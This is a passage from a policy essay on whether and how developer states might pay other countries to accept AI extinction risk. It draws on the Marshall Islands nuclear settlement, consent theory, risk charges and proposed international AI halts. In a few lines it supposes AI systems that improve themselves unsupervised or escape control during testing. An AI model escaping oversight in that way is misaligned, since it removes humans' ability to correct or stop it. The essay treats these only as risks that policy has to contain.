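The fund was supposed to last forever, but its budget made that unlikely. The agreement scheduled about $270 million in payments over the first 15 years, or $18 million a year, for health care, the four worst-affected atolls and a new claims tribunal. To pay that without touching the capital, the fund had to earn 12% a year. At a steady 8%, it would run out in the fifteenth year. At the 4% that a cautious manager might plan for, paying $18 million a year would have required a fund of $450 million, three times what the United States paid.

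The tribunal could rule on every claim, but the agreement set aside only $45.75 million for its awards in those 15 years. RNZ's *Nuclear claims tribunal awards compensation to Marshalls atoll* reports that the tribunal eventually awarded more than $90 million for illness and more than $1.2 billion for damage to land on Bikini, Enewetak and Utrik. The money set aside would have covered less than 4% of these awards. In 2007 the tribunal awarded about another $1 billion to the people of Rongelap. Claimants received almost none of the money awarded for land.

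The awards may have been too high. A 2005 report by the US Congressional Research Service, *Republic of the Marshall Islands Changed Circumstances Petition to Congress*, found the tribunal's general method for valuing lost land reasonable, but argued that the tribunal had used inflated rents and assumed that people lost more land, for longer, than they did. The tribunal had also relied on a stricter clean-up standard than the United States generally applies to its own weapons sites. But even if the land awards had been cut in half, they would still have been about 13 times what the agreement set aside for all awards.

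The health damage was easier to estimate for the whole population than for any one patient. In 2004 the US National Cancer Institute estimated that the tests would cause about 530 extra cancers among the 14,000 people exposed, on top of 5,600 that would have occurred anyway. About half of all the expected cancers had not been diagnosed by then, 46 years after the last test. Doctors cannot tell which cancers the tests caused, so the tribunal compensated everyone with certain cancers.

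The settlement came to about $10,700 for each exposed person, and the extra cancers amounted to an average added risk of 3.8%. If islanders consumed about $2,000 a year at the time, the prices worked out earlier imply that they would have needed roughly $9,100 to $13,700 to accept a 3.8% risk of death. So the payment might just have covered the cancers, if all of them were fatal, but it left nothing for lost homes and poisoned land, which a price based only on the risk of death leaves out.

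By 2004 the United States had spent between $520 million and $550 million on the damage from the tests, which was more than the settlement required. Congress had granted about half of this without any legal duty to do so. Marshallese officials replied that much of the money had paid for American research into radiation and had not directly helped the affected communities. A country counting what it has received should leave out whatever the payer spent for its own purposes.

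### A right to ask for more

The agreement allowed the Marshall Islands to ask Congress for more money if new damage came to light that nobody could reasonably have identified in 1986, and if that damage made the settlement "manifestly inadequate". But under the same article, Congress was not committed to paying anything.

The Marshall Islands used this right in September 2000 and asked for about $3.3 billion over 50 years. It argued in part that the United States had known more than it told the islanders. Records that the US Department of Energy declassified in the early 1990s indicated that the fallout had spread further than anyone had disclosed. In 2004 the State Department disputed the science and concluded that the request did not meet the conditions. The people of Bikini and Enewetak sued again in American courts in 2006 and lost.

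The country that owed the money decided whether it owed more, using evidence it had mostly collected itself. An AI agreement could easily repeat this mistake, since the developer holds most of the test results. A safer clause would let an independent panel re-estimate the risk each year and change the payment by a fixed formula. If the panel raised its estimate from 1% to 2%, the payment would at least double without any request to the developer's government. The recipient should also keep its claims over any danger the developer knew about and did not disclose.

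More money came only when the Compact needed renewing. The 1986 version had released the United States from liability for all further claims, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Marshall Islands Sign Deal on Nuclear Testing Impacts*. The two governments signed a new deal in October 2023, and Congress approved it in 2024. It provides about $2.3 billion in aid over 20 years, including about $700 million for a trust fund that can help communities affected by the tests. The trust fund money is less than a third of what the tribunal had awarded, and the 1986 settlement remains in force.

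The United States probably paid for strategic reasons more than legal ones. It tests missiles at Kwajalein, another Marshallese atoll, and wants to keep the Chinese military out of the region. The Compact gives it both, and its economic part has to be renegotiated every couple of decades. The islanders had a stronger bargaining position in 2023 than in 2004, although their claims over the nuclear tests were no stronger. As in the earlier bargaining example, the payment depended on what the small country could withhold rather than on the harm it had suffered.

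### What carries over to AI

The Korean order of events would suit an AI agreement well. The developer state's legislature could fix the payment and the limits on development in law, and non-developer states could then decide whether to accept. The limits could include an equivalent of the ban on spent fuel, such as a ban on AI systems that can improve themselves without human supervision. But inspectors can count drums of waste and measure radiation, while nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how close an AI system is to escaping control. An AI agreement would therefore need to limit things that inspectors can check, like the computing power used in a training run, even though these track the danger imperfectly.

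An auction like South Korea's would not work for AI risk. South Korea needed only one town, so it could look for the people who minded least, and residents of the three losing towns took on none of the risk. The 10.5% of Gyeongju voters who opposed the site could at least move away. An AI catastrophe would reach everyone, including people in countries that had rejected the payment. Korean law also allowed grants to neighbouring districts within five kilometres, but the equivalent area for AI would be the whole world.

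All three dangers were also survivable for the community as a whole, so Gyeongju's council could complain twenty years later about missing fees, and the Marshallese could return to Congress with new evidence. Terms could be corrected in the same way after a limited AI disaster, such as a failure that shut down hospitals in several countries. Nobody would be left to correct them after extinction, so the terms covering that risk have to be right from the start.

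Swiss and Korean voters could say no, and in both countries voters or protesters had stopped projects, so governments had to keep improving their offers or look elsewhere. A non-developer state is much closer to the position of the Marshall Islands, because AI development is already under way and the state has no veto. The Marshallese had one strong asset, their lawsuits, which the settlement permanently ended in return for a fixed sum. A country offered money for accepting AI risk should be most careful about permanently giving up its legal claims. It can agree not to obstruct development for a year at a time and still keep its right to claim for harm, to demand information and to object when the danger grows.

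## Judging whether a country's consent is valid

The government of the Marshall Islands signed its nuclear settlement, and nearly nine in ten Gyeongju voters backed their waste site, yet people still dispute whether either agreement was fair. An AI deal would face similar disputes. Suppose a developer state pays a government $120 billion to accept a 1% risk of extinction on behalf of its 50 million people, who each consume $2,000 a year. That is $2,400 a person, at the low end of the price worked out earlier, so it might be just enough to compensate an average citizen. A critic could still argue that the government's signature does not justify exposing its people to the risk.

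### Compensation that nobody has to pay

Around 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for policies that help some people and hurt others. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The winners don't have to actually pay, so the project in the earlier bargaining example, which gains its developer 100 and does 60 in harm to others, passes even if the others get nothing.

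The usual defence of not compensating everyone who loses from a government decision is reasonable within one country. A government makes thousands of decisions, so someone who loses from a new airport may gain from a new railway, and taxes can help anyone who keeps losing. Compensating every loser each time would be wasteful. But the United States and Chad have no common tax system, and extinction would leave no later decisions to even things out.

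Kaldor's and Hicks's versions can also disagree when the risk is large. Kaldor asked whether the winners could compensate the losers, and Hicks asked whether the losers could pay the winners to stop. On the earlier estimates for a 10% risk, each person in our country would need another $2,000 a year to accept the risk but would give up at most $620 a year to remove it. Suppose the project earned its developer $1,000 a year per person. The project would fail Kaldor's version because the developer could not afford to pay each person $2,000. It would pass Hicks's because the most each person would pay to stop it is less than the $1,000 the developer would lose. Neither version tests for consent, because neither requires anyone to ask the losers.

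### When Nozick would let a risky act go ahead

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Nozick (1974) argued that people who gain from a project should actually compensate those who lose. He thought that individual rights limit what anyone may do for the general good. If an airport's benefits exceed the harm from its noise, the people who benefit should still compensate the neighbours, for instance by soundproofing their houses and paying for any remaining loss in value.

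But Nozick also thought that payment was sometimes not enough, partly because of who keeps the gains from exchange. In the bargaining example, a payment of 60 would cover the harm but leave the developer with the whole net gain, while outsiders with a veto would get 80. He called the larger sum market compensation, and thought the two sides could best find it by negotiating. By that standard our deal probably underpays, since $2,400 covers little more than the harm.

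Nozick also argued that a society has good reason to prohibit acts that people would fear even if they expected full compensation. Someone might think a neighbour lucky to have collected $2,000 for a broken arm. But if a stranger said he might break their own arm next month and would pay them $2,000 if he did, they would spend the month afraid. If he paid only the people whose arms he broke, everyone else he frightened would get nothing. Having a car taken and paid for afterwards doesn't cause that kind of fear, but the prospect of extinction probably does. The argument therefore counts against imposing the risk and paying later, but not against a deal with people who really consented beforehand.

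Nozick allowed some acts without prior consent if the victims are compensated afterwards, the acts don't cause such fear, their benefits are large, and agreement is impossible or very expensive to get. The main obstacle to agreement here is that many people might refuse, and a victim's refusal doesn't make agreement "impossible" in this sense. Asking billions of people would be cheap compared with the stakes, even if a developer state claimed that it couldn't be done. If a referendum cost $5 a voter, consulting the more than 4 billion adults outside the United States and China would cost a little over $20 billion, less than a thousandth of the $38 trillion that a 1% risk would call for.

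Nozick considered three rules for risky acts: prohibit the act, pay only the people it harms, or pay everyone it endangers. When the risk is death, he thought paying everyone exposed might be the best available substitute for compensating the dead. This is the strongest support in his chapter for paying countries to accept AI risk. He also described a cheaper system in which victims' estates receive the money and people can sell their right to it while they are alive, but nobody would buy that right if the risk were extinction.

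He found no principled way to say how small a risk must be for imposing it to violate nobody's rights. The tradition he worked in treats even the theft of a penny as a violation. If a life is valued at $360,000, the earlier estimate for our country, a 1-in-36-million risk of death is an expected harm of one penny, and nobody could measure an AI risk that precisely. Small risks also add up. A regulator who looks at training runs one by one might approve ten that each carry a 0.1% risk, for a total risk of about 1%.

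Charles Fried, a legal philosopher whom Nozick discusses, suggested that people would agree to impose normal risks on one another, much as drivers accept some danger from other drivers in return for being free to drive. Chad would gain nothing from such a bargain over AI because it has no frontier AI project that could endanger Americans, so it would need a payment instead.

### Who can sign for a country

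Under international law, a government that controls its country can generally make treaties for it, however it came to power. A developer might therefore prefer to deal with a corrupt ruler, paying $1 billion into accounts the ruler controls instead of $120 billion to the population. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state cancel its consent if another party to the negotiations bribed its representative. But a ruler who took the bribe is unlikely to use that right, and the rule does not cover a ruler who steals money that the developer properly paid to the treasury.

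Refusing to deal with such governments would leave their citizens bearing the same risk and receiving nothing. Paying citizens directly would bypass the ruler but would not make the ruler's signature any more representative. The developer could fairly call the money compensation, but could not claim that the people had agreed.

An elected government has a better claim to speak for its people, but they will disagree among themselves. Suppose half of the country's 50 million citizens would accept the risk for $1,000 each and the other half would need $3,800. Paying everyone the average, $2,400, would leave the second half $1,400 worse off by their own estimate, even though the deal looks fair on average. Paying everyone $3,800 would fix this but cost $190 billion in total, and it still wouldn't satisfy people who would refuse at any price.

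Democracies impose dangers on citizens who object, for example by building nuclear power stations or going to war. A government that needed unanimous consent for every such decision could do almost nothing. But people who lose an ordinary vote can campaign to reverse it, whereas extinction would be permanent. That is a good reason to require more than a bare majority to accept a risk of extinction, perhaps two thirds of voters in a referendum, and to hold the vote again when estimates of the danger change.

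Nearly three in ten of the world's people are under 18 and could not vote. Parents may accept a risky operation for a child only for the child's own good, so a government that spent the whole $120 billion on today's adults would have a weak claim to have acted for its children. Nozick noticed a similar unfairness in Fried's scheme, where children who die from risks adults impose never get their own turn to benefit.

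People who are not yet born can't consent to the risk. If a catastrophe left survivors, their descendants would have to live with the damage. Some philosophers would argue that extinction wrongs no future people, since they would never exist, but this is contested. A government could put part of the payment into a trust for later generations, but the money would go mainly to people who had escaped the catastrophe.

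Groups outside government also claim to speak for poorer countries. In APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, two civil society networks told a United Nations meeting in July 2026 that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy" and that communities in the South have no power to shape it. They called for publicly owned computing power and an end to what they see as the extraction of labour and minerals. Nobody elected these networks, and many citizens of poorer countries are far more enthusiastic about AI. Their objection still matters to the design of a deal, because a government that signed without consulting its critics would give its successor a reason to withdraw.

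### Why one country cannot accept the risk alone

Even a perfectly democratic government could consent only for its own people. If Kenya takes payment to accept the risk and Peru refuses, a catastrophe that causes human extinction would kill Peruvians too. Kenya can give up its own citizens' claims and promise not to obstruct the developer, but it can't give the developer permission to endanger Peru.

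Requiring every government to agree would probably block any deal, even without bargaining tricks, because some governments would sincerely disagree. If each of 190 governments independently had a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree would be about 1 in 17,000. If each had a 99% chance, it would be only 15%.

Supporters of a deal can point out that a refusal affects other countries too. If one government could block the project, patients everywhere might wait longer for new medicines because of a decision they had no part in. It is hard to see why one country's refusal should bind everyone if its acceptance can't. The two are not quite equal, though, because a mistaken refusal delays the benefits and can be corrected later, while a mistaken acceptance could leave no country with any choices left.

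So the decision has to be collective, and no existing body is well suited to make it. In the United Nations General Assembly, Tuvalu's about 10,000 people have the same vote as India's 1.4 billion, and a majority of members could represent less than a tenth of humanity. In the Security Council, the United States and China each have a veto. A fairer rule might require approval from most governments, including governments that represent most of the people living outside the developer states. Dissenting countries should receive the same payment as everyone else and keep all their legal claims.

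### The World Bank memo on toxic waste

The best-known dispute about moving danger to poor countries began with *The Lawrence Summers Memo* (Summers, 1991), a World Bank memo dated 12 December 1991. Lawrence Summers, then the Bank's chief economist, asked whether the Bank should encourage more dirty industries to move to less developed countries. He argued that the cost of health-damaging pollution depends on the earnings people lose when they fall ill or die, so it is lowest where wages are lowest. He called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country "impeccable".

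The memo also argued that the first units of pollution probably do less harm than later ones, so clean places can absorb more, and it called thinly populated African countries "vastly underpolluted". It added that demand for a clean environment rises with income. For example, people worry less about a tiny added risk of a cancer of old age where many children die before they are five.

The memo soon leaked, and Harvard Magazine's *Toxic Memo* (2001) recounts that a journalist asked Summers about it at a news conference nearly ten years later. Left Business Observer, a critical newsletter, names Lant Pritchett as a second author, and Multinational Monitor (1998) reports that Summers later described the memo as ironic. Whatever its purpose, economists and philosophers still discuss the argument because it is hard to say exactly where it goes wrong.

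Suppose that a certain amount of waste would kill one worker ten years before retirement. If the worker earns $50,000 a year in a rich country, the lost earnings are $500,000. If the worker earns $1,000 a year in a poor one, they are $10,000, so moving the waste there appears to save $490,000. One objection is that this measure places a lower value on the lives of poor people. Another is that the argument, like the Kaldor-Hicks test, requires only that the rich country could compensate the poor one. The rich country could pay nothing and keep the whole $490,000. Even if it paid, a minister might keep the money instead of passing it on to the villagers who breathe the fumes.

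The reply is that banning the trade can leave poor people worse off. If the village estimates the harm at $400,000 and would receive $1 million, a ban costs it $600,000, which it might have spent on a clinic. Outsiders who find the trade distasteful seldom offer the money themselves. This reply is strong when the villagers know the danger, receive the payment and can say no.

Governments mostly sided with the critics. In 1995 the members of the Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste, agreed to ban exports of such waste from rich countries to poorer ones, and the ban took effect in 2019. Many of the poorer countries had pushed for the ban, which weakens the charge that it was paternalistic. A government acting alone may accept waste because a neighbour would otherwise take the waste and the money, so these countries can all be better off if none of them can accept it.

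Summers's efficiency argument does not apply to AI. Shipping waste abroad protects the people who used to live near it, but paying Chad to accept extinction risk does not reduce anyone's risk. The reply to his critics may apply even more strongly, though, because a country that turns down an AI payment still bears the risk and goes without the money, while a village that turns down the waste at least avoids the fumes.

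### Whether poverty or the lack of an alternative spoils consent

If the developer would have continued the project even if the country had refused, the country could only choose whether to be paid for facing the risk. Taking the money was sensible, but accepting it doesn't show that the country thought the risk was worth running. A critic should therefore ask what the developer would have done after a refusal.

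Having no good alternative does not always make consent invalid. A dying patient can consent to a dangerous operation, because the surgeon did not cause the illness and is offering a way out. A robber's victim also chooses the better of two options, but the robber created the threat. A developer state is like the surgeon in that it did not cause Chad's poverty, but like the robber in that it created the danger from its own AI. So poverty alone is a weaker objection than the fact that the state offering payment also creates the risk.

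Treaty law is of little help in judging whether a country's consent is valid. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by unlawfully threatening or using force. The rule does not cover economic pressure, although some developing countries wanted it to. A developer that threatened to cut off a country's AI services unless the country signed would probably not violate treaty law.

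Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, doubt that such arrangements help weaker countries much. They argue that "sharing" may keep those countries dependent, and that past schemes have rarely changed who holds power. For example, poorer countries have often supplied genetic material for medical research without getting access to the resulting pandemic products. They suggest that countries with market leverage, such as India, could demand better terms for others. Consent to an AI deal would be more convincing if the developer first paid for basic needs without conditions, because the government could then refuse the rest of the deal without its hospitals running short.

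### The case for letting countries choose

People routinely accept some risk of death for gain, such as when they drive to work or take a job on a fishing boat, and few would say their consent is invalid merely because they did it for money. A poorer country may also have reasons to take a gamble that a richer one would refuse, for example if risky AI development would bring medical progress ten years sooner and that progress would halve deaths among young children.

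| | Country with high child mortality | Country with low child mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 50 million | 50 million |
| Births a year | 1.5 million | 500,000 |
| Children who die before age five | 7% | 0.4% |
| Deaths prevented over ten years | 525,000 | 10,000 |
| Years of life gained | about 32 million | about 750,000 |
| Expected years lost to a 1% extinction risk | 20 million | 20 million |

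The last two rows assume that each child saved would live another 60 or 75 years and the average citizen has 40 years left to live. The first country gains more than it loses, while the second loses far more than it gains. A philosopher in the second country who wants to forbid the deal should have to explain why parents in the first country must wait.

The weak point is the assumption that the children need frontier AI. Many of them die because they lack vaccines, clean water or a nearby clinic, and if money could provide those, there would be little reason to take the risk.

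The calculation also leaves out everyone outside the country. For the whole world, a 1% risk means an expected loss of about 3.3 billion years of life, a hundred times what the first country gains. Just under 5 million children under five die each year worldwide, so halving that number for ten years would save about 1.5 billion years of life. Better health for adults could make up the difference, so the gamble isn't absurd. But refusing to let one country take it is not paternalism. Paternalism means protecting people from their own choices, and most of the people at risk here live in other countries.

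### What people have told pollsters

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 show where people are hopeful or worried about AI, but none of those described here measured how large a risk of extinction people would accept or what payment they would want. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June on a poll by the British firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Nigerians were the most positive on balance about how AI would affect society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil, while Americans and Canadians were the most negative.

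Other surveys have found a similar pattern. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies tend to think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, and that differences in age and education don't explain the gap with rich countries. Gallup found that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026). But enthusiasm may be fading. Ipsos (2026) found that people in 17 of 28 countries had become less likely over the past year to think AI brings more benefits than drawbacks.

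These results are evidence that many people in poorer countries want AI, but only weak evidence that they would accept a risk of extinction to get it. Someone who likes a translation app can answer positively without having thought about catastrophe.

Polls that mention extinction get more cautious answers, and most of these polls come from richer countries. In September 2026 Public First polled people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States for Politico (reported by Vesti.az in *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*). Between 45% and 51% in each country said that AI had gone far enough and should slow down to reduce the risks, while 31% to 40% wanted more powerful models for their benefits. Between 55% and 65% rated the risk that AI destroys humanity as at least moderate. *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de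 l'humanité* (Loupia, 2026) puts the French figure at 62.3%. A government in any of these countries that signed a deal to accept the risk would be going against the most common view among its citizens.

Poll results within a single country can depend on how the question is worded. *Egy friss felmérés szerint a magyarok valós veszélynek tartják, hogy az AI* (Molnár, 2026) reports that most Hungarians in an October survey would support halting AI development. Yet in a nine-country survey published two months earlier, more than 40% of Hungarians gave a neutral answer or none when asked about AI's merits. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) concludes from that survey that the public wants rules rather than bans. Many people probably have no settled view, so a government should not treat one poll as a mandate.

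Some standard survey questions could not produce a price even in principle. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents placed AI on a seven-point scale from "Always an opportunity" to "Always a risk", so a 5 could reflect worry about jobs or about extinction. Another, more useful item measures support for working with other countries on global problems "even if this reduces" national sovereignty, which bears on whether citizens would accept a collective decision about AI.

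A better survey would describe the deal itself. It could ask people in Kenya or Peru whether they would accept an added 1% chance that everyone dies within ten years in return for a stated yearly payment to each person. Different groups would see different payments, and some would see a 0.1% risk, to test whether answers depend on the size of the risk. One group should be offered no money, since the Swiss villagers' support fell when researchers offered payment. With about 1,000 people in each group, the results would be accurate to within roughly three percentage points. Six groups in each of 20 countries would take 120,000 interviews and cost $2.4 million at $20 each, or 0.002% of the $120 billion in our example.

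## Comparing payment for acceptance with payment for restraint

A government could use a good survey to find out how much compensation its people would want for bearing the risk. It would still have to decide what the developer pays for, and that decision determines whether the payment makes anyone safer.

Suppose a developer can build an AI system fast or carefully. Fast development would earn the developer 100 and carry a 2% risk of catastrophe, while careful development would earn 90 and carry a 1% risk. Each percentage point of risk costs outsiders 30, so fast development costs them 60 and careful development costs them 30.

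### A lump sum or a charge for each point of risk

If the developer pays outsiders a lump sum of 60 to accept the risk, it owes the same amount whether it builds fast or carefully. It keeps 40 by going fast and 30 by being careful, so it goes fast. If it instead owes 30 for each percentage point of risk, it keeps 40 by going fast and 60 by being careful, so it is careful.

| | Developer keeps, if fast | Developer keeps, if careful | Developer's choice | Outsiders, after harm and payment | Joint value |
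|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 100 | 90 | Fast | −60 | 40 |
| Lump sum of 60 | 40 | 30 | Fast | 0 | 40 |
| Charge of 30 a point | 40 | 60 | Careful | 0 | 60 |

Outsiders do equally well under the lump sum and the charge, but the developer does better under the charge. Changing the size of the lump sum would not change how the developer builds.

The rate doesn't have to be exactly right. Being careful costs the developer 10 and removes one point of risk, so any rate above 10 would change its choice. At a rate of 5, it would pay 10 and go fast anyway. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) warn that companies may treat a tax as a fee in this way and carry on as before. A rate above 90 would stop even the careful project, although that project is worth 60 to the two sides together. At a rate of 40, outsiders would receive 10 more than they lose for each point of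 risk, so their governments would profit from a more dangerous project.

A constant rate suits only small risks, because larger ones cost disproportionately more and the largest have no acceptable price. The rate should therefore rise with the risk, up to a limit that the developer may not exceed at any price.

The developer has the same reason to be careful whoever receives the money. An American tax on AI risk could make Kenyans safer even if the US Treasury kept all of it, but it would not compensate them. Faivre and Cen note that tax revenue doesn't automatically reach the people an activity harms, unless the law reserves it for them.

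### Finding a measure of risk that both sides trust

Faivre and Cen describe the probability of an AI catastrophe as inherently speculative. That is a serious problem for compensation but a smaller one for incentives, because the developer's choice depends only on the difference between the two estimates. If assessors overestimate both risks, putting the fast project at 3% and the careful one at 2%, the developer still saves 30 by being careful. If they estimate 2% and 1.8%, being careful saves only 6 in charges and costs 10, so the developer chooses the fast project. At a rate of 30 per percentage point, assessors have to find the careful project at least a third of a point safer for the developer to choose it.

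The risk estimate affects whether the project goes ahead. If the developer's experts put the careful project's risk at 0.2% and the outsiders' experts put it at 4%, the charge is 6 under the first estimate and 120 under the second, and at 120 the developer abandons the project. Averaging the two would encourage each side to appoint experts with extreme estimates. The median estimate from a panel whose members both sides had approved would be harder to manipulate, though the panel would still be guessing.

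Another approach is to charge for something easier to observe. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) suggests a tax equal to R × M, where R is the revenue from an AI system and M is its misalignment, scored from 0 (it does what humanity wants) to 1 (it does the opposite). A system with revenue of $50 billion and a score of 0.1 would owe $5 billion. But nobody has a trusted way to score misalignment, and a system that escaped during testing would have earned no revenue to tax.

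Faivre and Cen argue that when harm is hard to reverse, the charge should fall on the activity that produces it and not on later sales. For AI, this could mean a charge on the computing power used in training. But a developer would owe the same amount whether or not it spent six months on safety tests, so the charge would need a large discount for precautions that independent testers had confirmed.

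### Apocalypse insurance

Under a proposal called apocalypse insurance, AI developers would pay everyone alive now for the risk of killing them later, and more reckless developers would pay higher premiums. Ordinary liability insurance wouldn't work, because an insurer that never expected a claim would sell cover against extinction for almost nothing.

At the prices worked out earlier, a company worth $1.75 trillion would have to spend its entire value on premiums to compensate people outside the United States and China for a risk of between 1 in 3,300 and 1 in 2,200. If the true risk is near 5%, apocalypse insurance amounts to a ban. Its supporters can reasonably answer that a company unable to pay for a risk to other people's lives should not impose it. The calculation should also deduct any benefits people would get from the project without paying for them, such as cheaper medicine, and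 these could be large.

Developers could try to borrow against their future gains or pay in shares of them. But if a developer rushes to produce gains of 100 when a more careful rival would soon have produced 90, it adds only 10 and should be able to pledge only that 10.

Someone would also have to set the premium. One suggestion is to use prediction markets, where people bet on future events, but nobody could collect on a winning bet that humanity would die out. No existing institution could bill developers on behalf of eight billion people, either. A person can therefore accept the principle behind apocalypse insurance and still prefer that governments stop the dangerous work.

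### Access to AI in return for safety rules

Developer states could offer the same benefits in exchange for restraint. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed a group of countries, led by the United States and its democratic allies, that would make three linked commitments. Each member would regulate its own frontier developers. Members that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. All members would keep advanced chips and high-risk models away from countries outside the group.

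The plan relies on control of the chip supply. O'Keefe estimated that the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90% of the value of the supply chain, so a country the group expelled would struggle to build frontier AI. This leverage will shrink if China builds its own chip industry. O'Keefe left open whether China could join.

Kenya would receive benefits for agreeing to regulate frontier developers and help control the chip trade. This requires little of Kenya today because it has no frontier developers and doesn't make the chips, though the promise could matter if training dangerous systems became cheap. Most of the reduction in risk would have to come from the United States regulating its own companies. O'Keefe concedes that governments may be lenient with their national champions and would find it even harder to regulate their own AI projects. A non-developer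 state should therefore judge the offer mainly by the rules the United States accepts for itself.

O'Keefe also warns that a recipient might leave the group and keep the chips and models it had received. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests small, reversible steps for a similar reason. China, for instance, might halt its most advanced work without dismantling its programme, so it could restart if the United States broke its promises.

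Later proposals also use chips as the reward. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would bar a country from importing advanced chips unless an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. But the United States might want other things besides safety in return for chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using them to make deals with "geopolitical swing states" as part of a strategy that also aims to protect America's lead in AI. A country that has already received chips for siding with Washington has less reason to accept safety rules to get them.

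### A halt that keeps existing AI available

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a much stricter bargain. MIRI expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing systems, and developers could still build narrow ones for purposes such as self-driving cars.

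The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than some strong 2025 models needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so people with 16 or fewer could not easily break the rules.

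Better algorithms would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. They would therefore also ban some AI research, which they admit is normally a bad idea.

| | Chips for Peace | MIRI agreement |
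|---|---|---|
| Who provides the benefits | Members that gain most from AI | The coalition, led by the United States and China |
| Who receives them | Members, especially poorer ones | Countries that join |
| What recipients get | Access to models, computing capacity, training or cash | Security, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses |
| What recipients give up | Unregulated frontier AI, and chip sales to non-members | Large training runs, some research and unmonitored chip clusters |
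| Who checks | International inspectors, other members and intelligence agencies | American and Chinese inspectors, a technical body, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers |
| Penalty for cheating | Expulsion, with loss of chips and models | Sanctions, loss of chips and, as a last resort, military force |

For Peru, the MIRI agreement would be a very good deal on safety, since Peru would give up almost nothing, but it would give Peru little influence. In the draft treaty that accompanies the 2025 version of *An International Agreement*, the United States and China are the only initial members of the council that sets policy. They pay the regular budget, and each can veto decisions. If they later agreed to raise the training limit, Peru could not stop them. It could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable any large chip clusters.

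Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead and create powers that a government could abuse. They also say that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to it.

### When states might stop without being paid

Many critics of a halt argue that each developer state does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests that claim with a model in which two states each decide whether to race or pause. If the race ends without a catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If there is a catastrophe, both states suffer a loss of C. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

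If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

C ≥ W × q × (1 − e^(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1

where q is the rival's chance of winning if both pause, s is the chance that a racer's system is safe (0.85), and B measures how much racing improves a state's chance of winning. B equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If the rivals are equal, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1, then B is 1.5 and the threshold is 1.6. Each state will then match a pause if it thinks a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good.

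A second formula gives the threshold for pausing while the rival races. For two equal rivals, the results are:

| | Lowest C at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | Lowest C at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If the winner takes all and σ is 0.1, both states race when C is below 1.6 and both pause when it is above 8.9. Between those values, each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same, so paying them would waste money and inspectors would be much more useful.

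The earlier utility function suggests roughly where C might lie. With k = 2, a person's loss from dying is 4.5 times their gain from unlimited consumption. A state that weighed the outcomes the same way would be in the range where the answer depends on trust. Leaders who care more about national power than their citizens do would have a lower C.

Now suppose one state is ahead and would have a 90% chance of winning if both paused. With a C of 2, the leader pauses, but the other state races because its threshold is 3.7. Raising the loser's share of the prize lowers that threshold, so paying the state that is behind could help secure a pause, as it did in Tan's model. The formula does not include payments to the rest of the world.

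The model probably makes pausing look too easy. It assumes that pausing removes the whole risk and that a state which pauses loses only its position in the race, so it leaves out delayed cures and slower growth. It also assumes a 15% risk, which is higher than the 5% to 10% in the middle of surveyed opinion. At 5%, the threshold rises from 1.6 to 2.9. Roussel and colleagues say that the scope for a moratorium currently appears limited, and they expect more competitors to reduce it. They argue that governments' fear of losing control is growing, but most of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, before the United States told the United Nations that it rejected global control of AI.

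### When the endangered countries pay

If a developer state won't slow down for its own sake, outsiders could pay it to. In the example at the start of this section, being careful costs the developer 10 and spares outsiders 30, so any payment between 10 and 30 leaves both sides better off. If they split the gain equally, the payment is 20. The developer then chooses the careful project, as it did under the charge, and the joint value is again 60. But the developer ends up with 110 and outsiders with −50, because they pay 20 and still bear 30 in harm.

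Countries outside the United States and China might be able to afford to pay AI companies to slow down. If slowing down cost a company worth $1.75 trillion a tenth of its value, compensating it would cost these countries about $27 per person. The earlier estimate was that people would give up about 4% of their consumption to remove a 1% risk, so someone who consumes $2,000 a year would pay up to $80 every year. However, these countries would have to pay every serious competitor, and each government would prefer that others pay.

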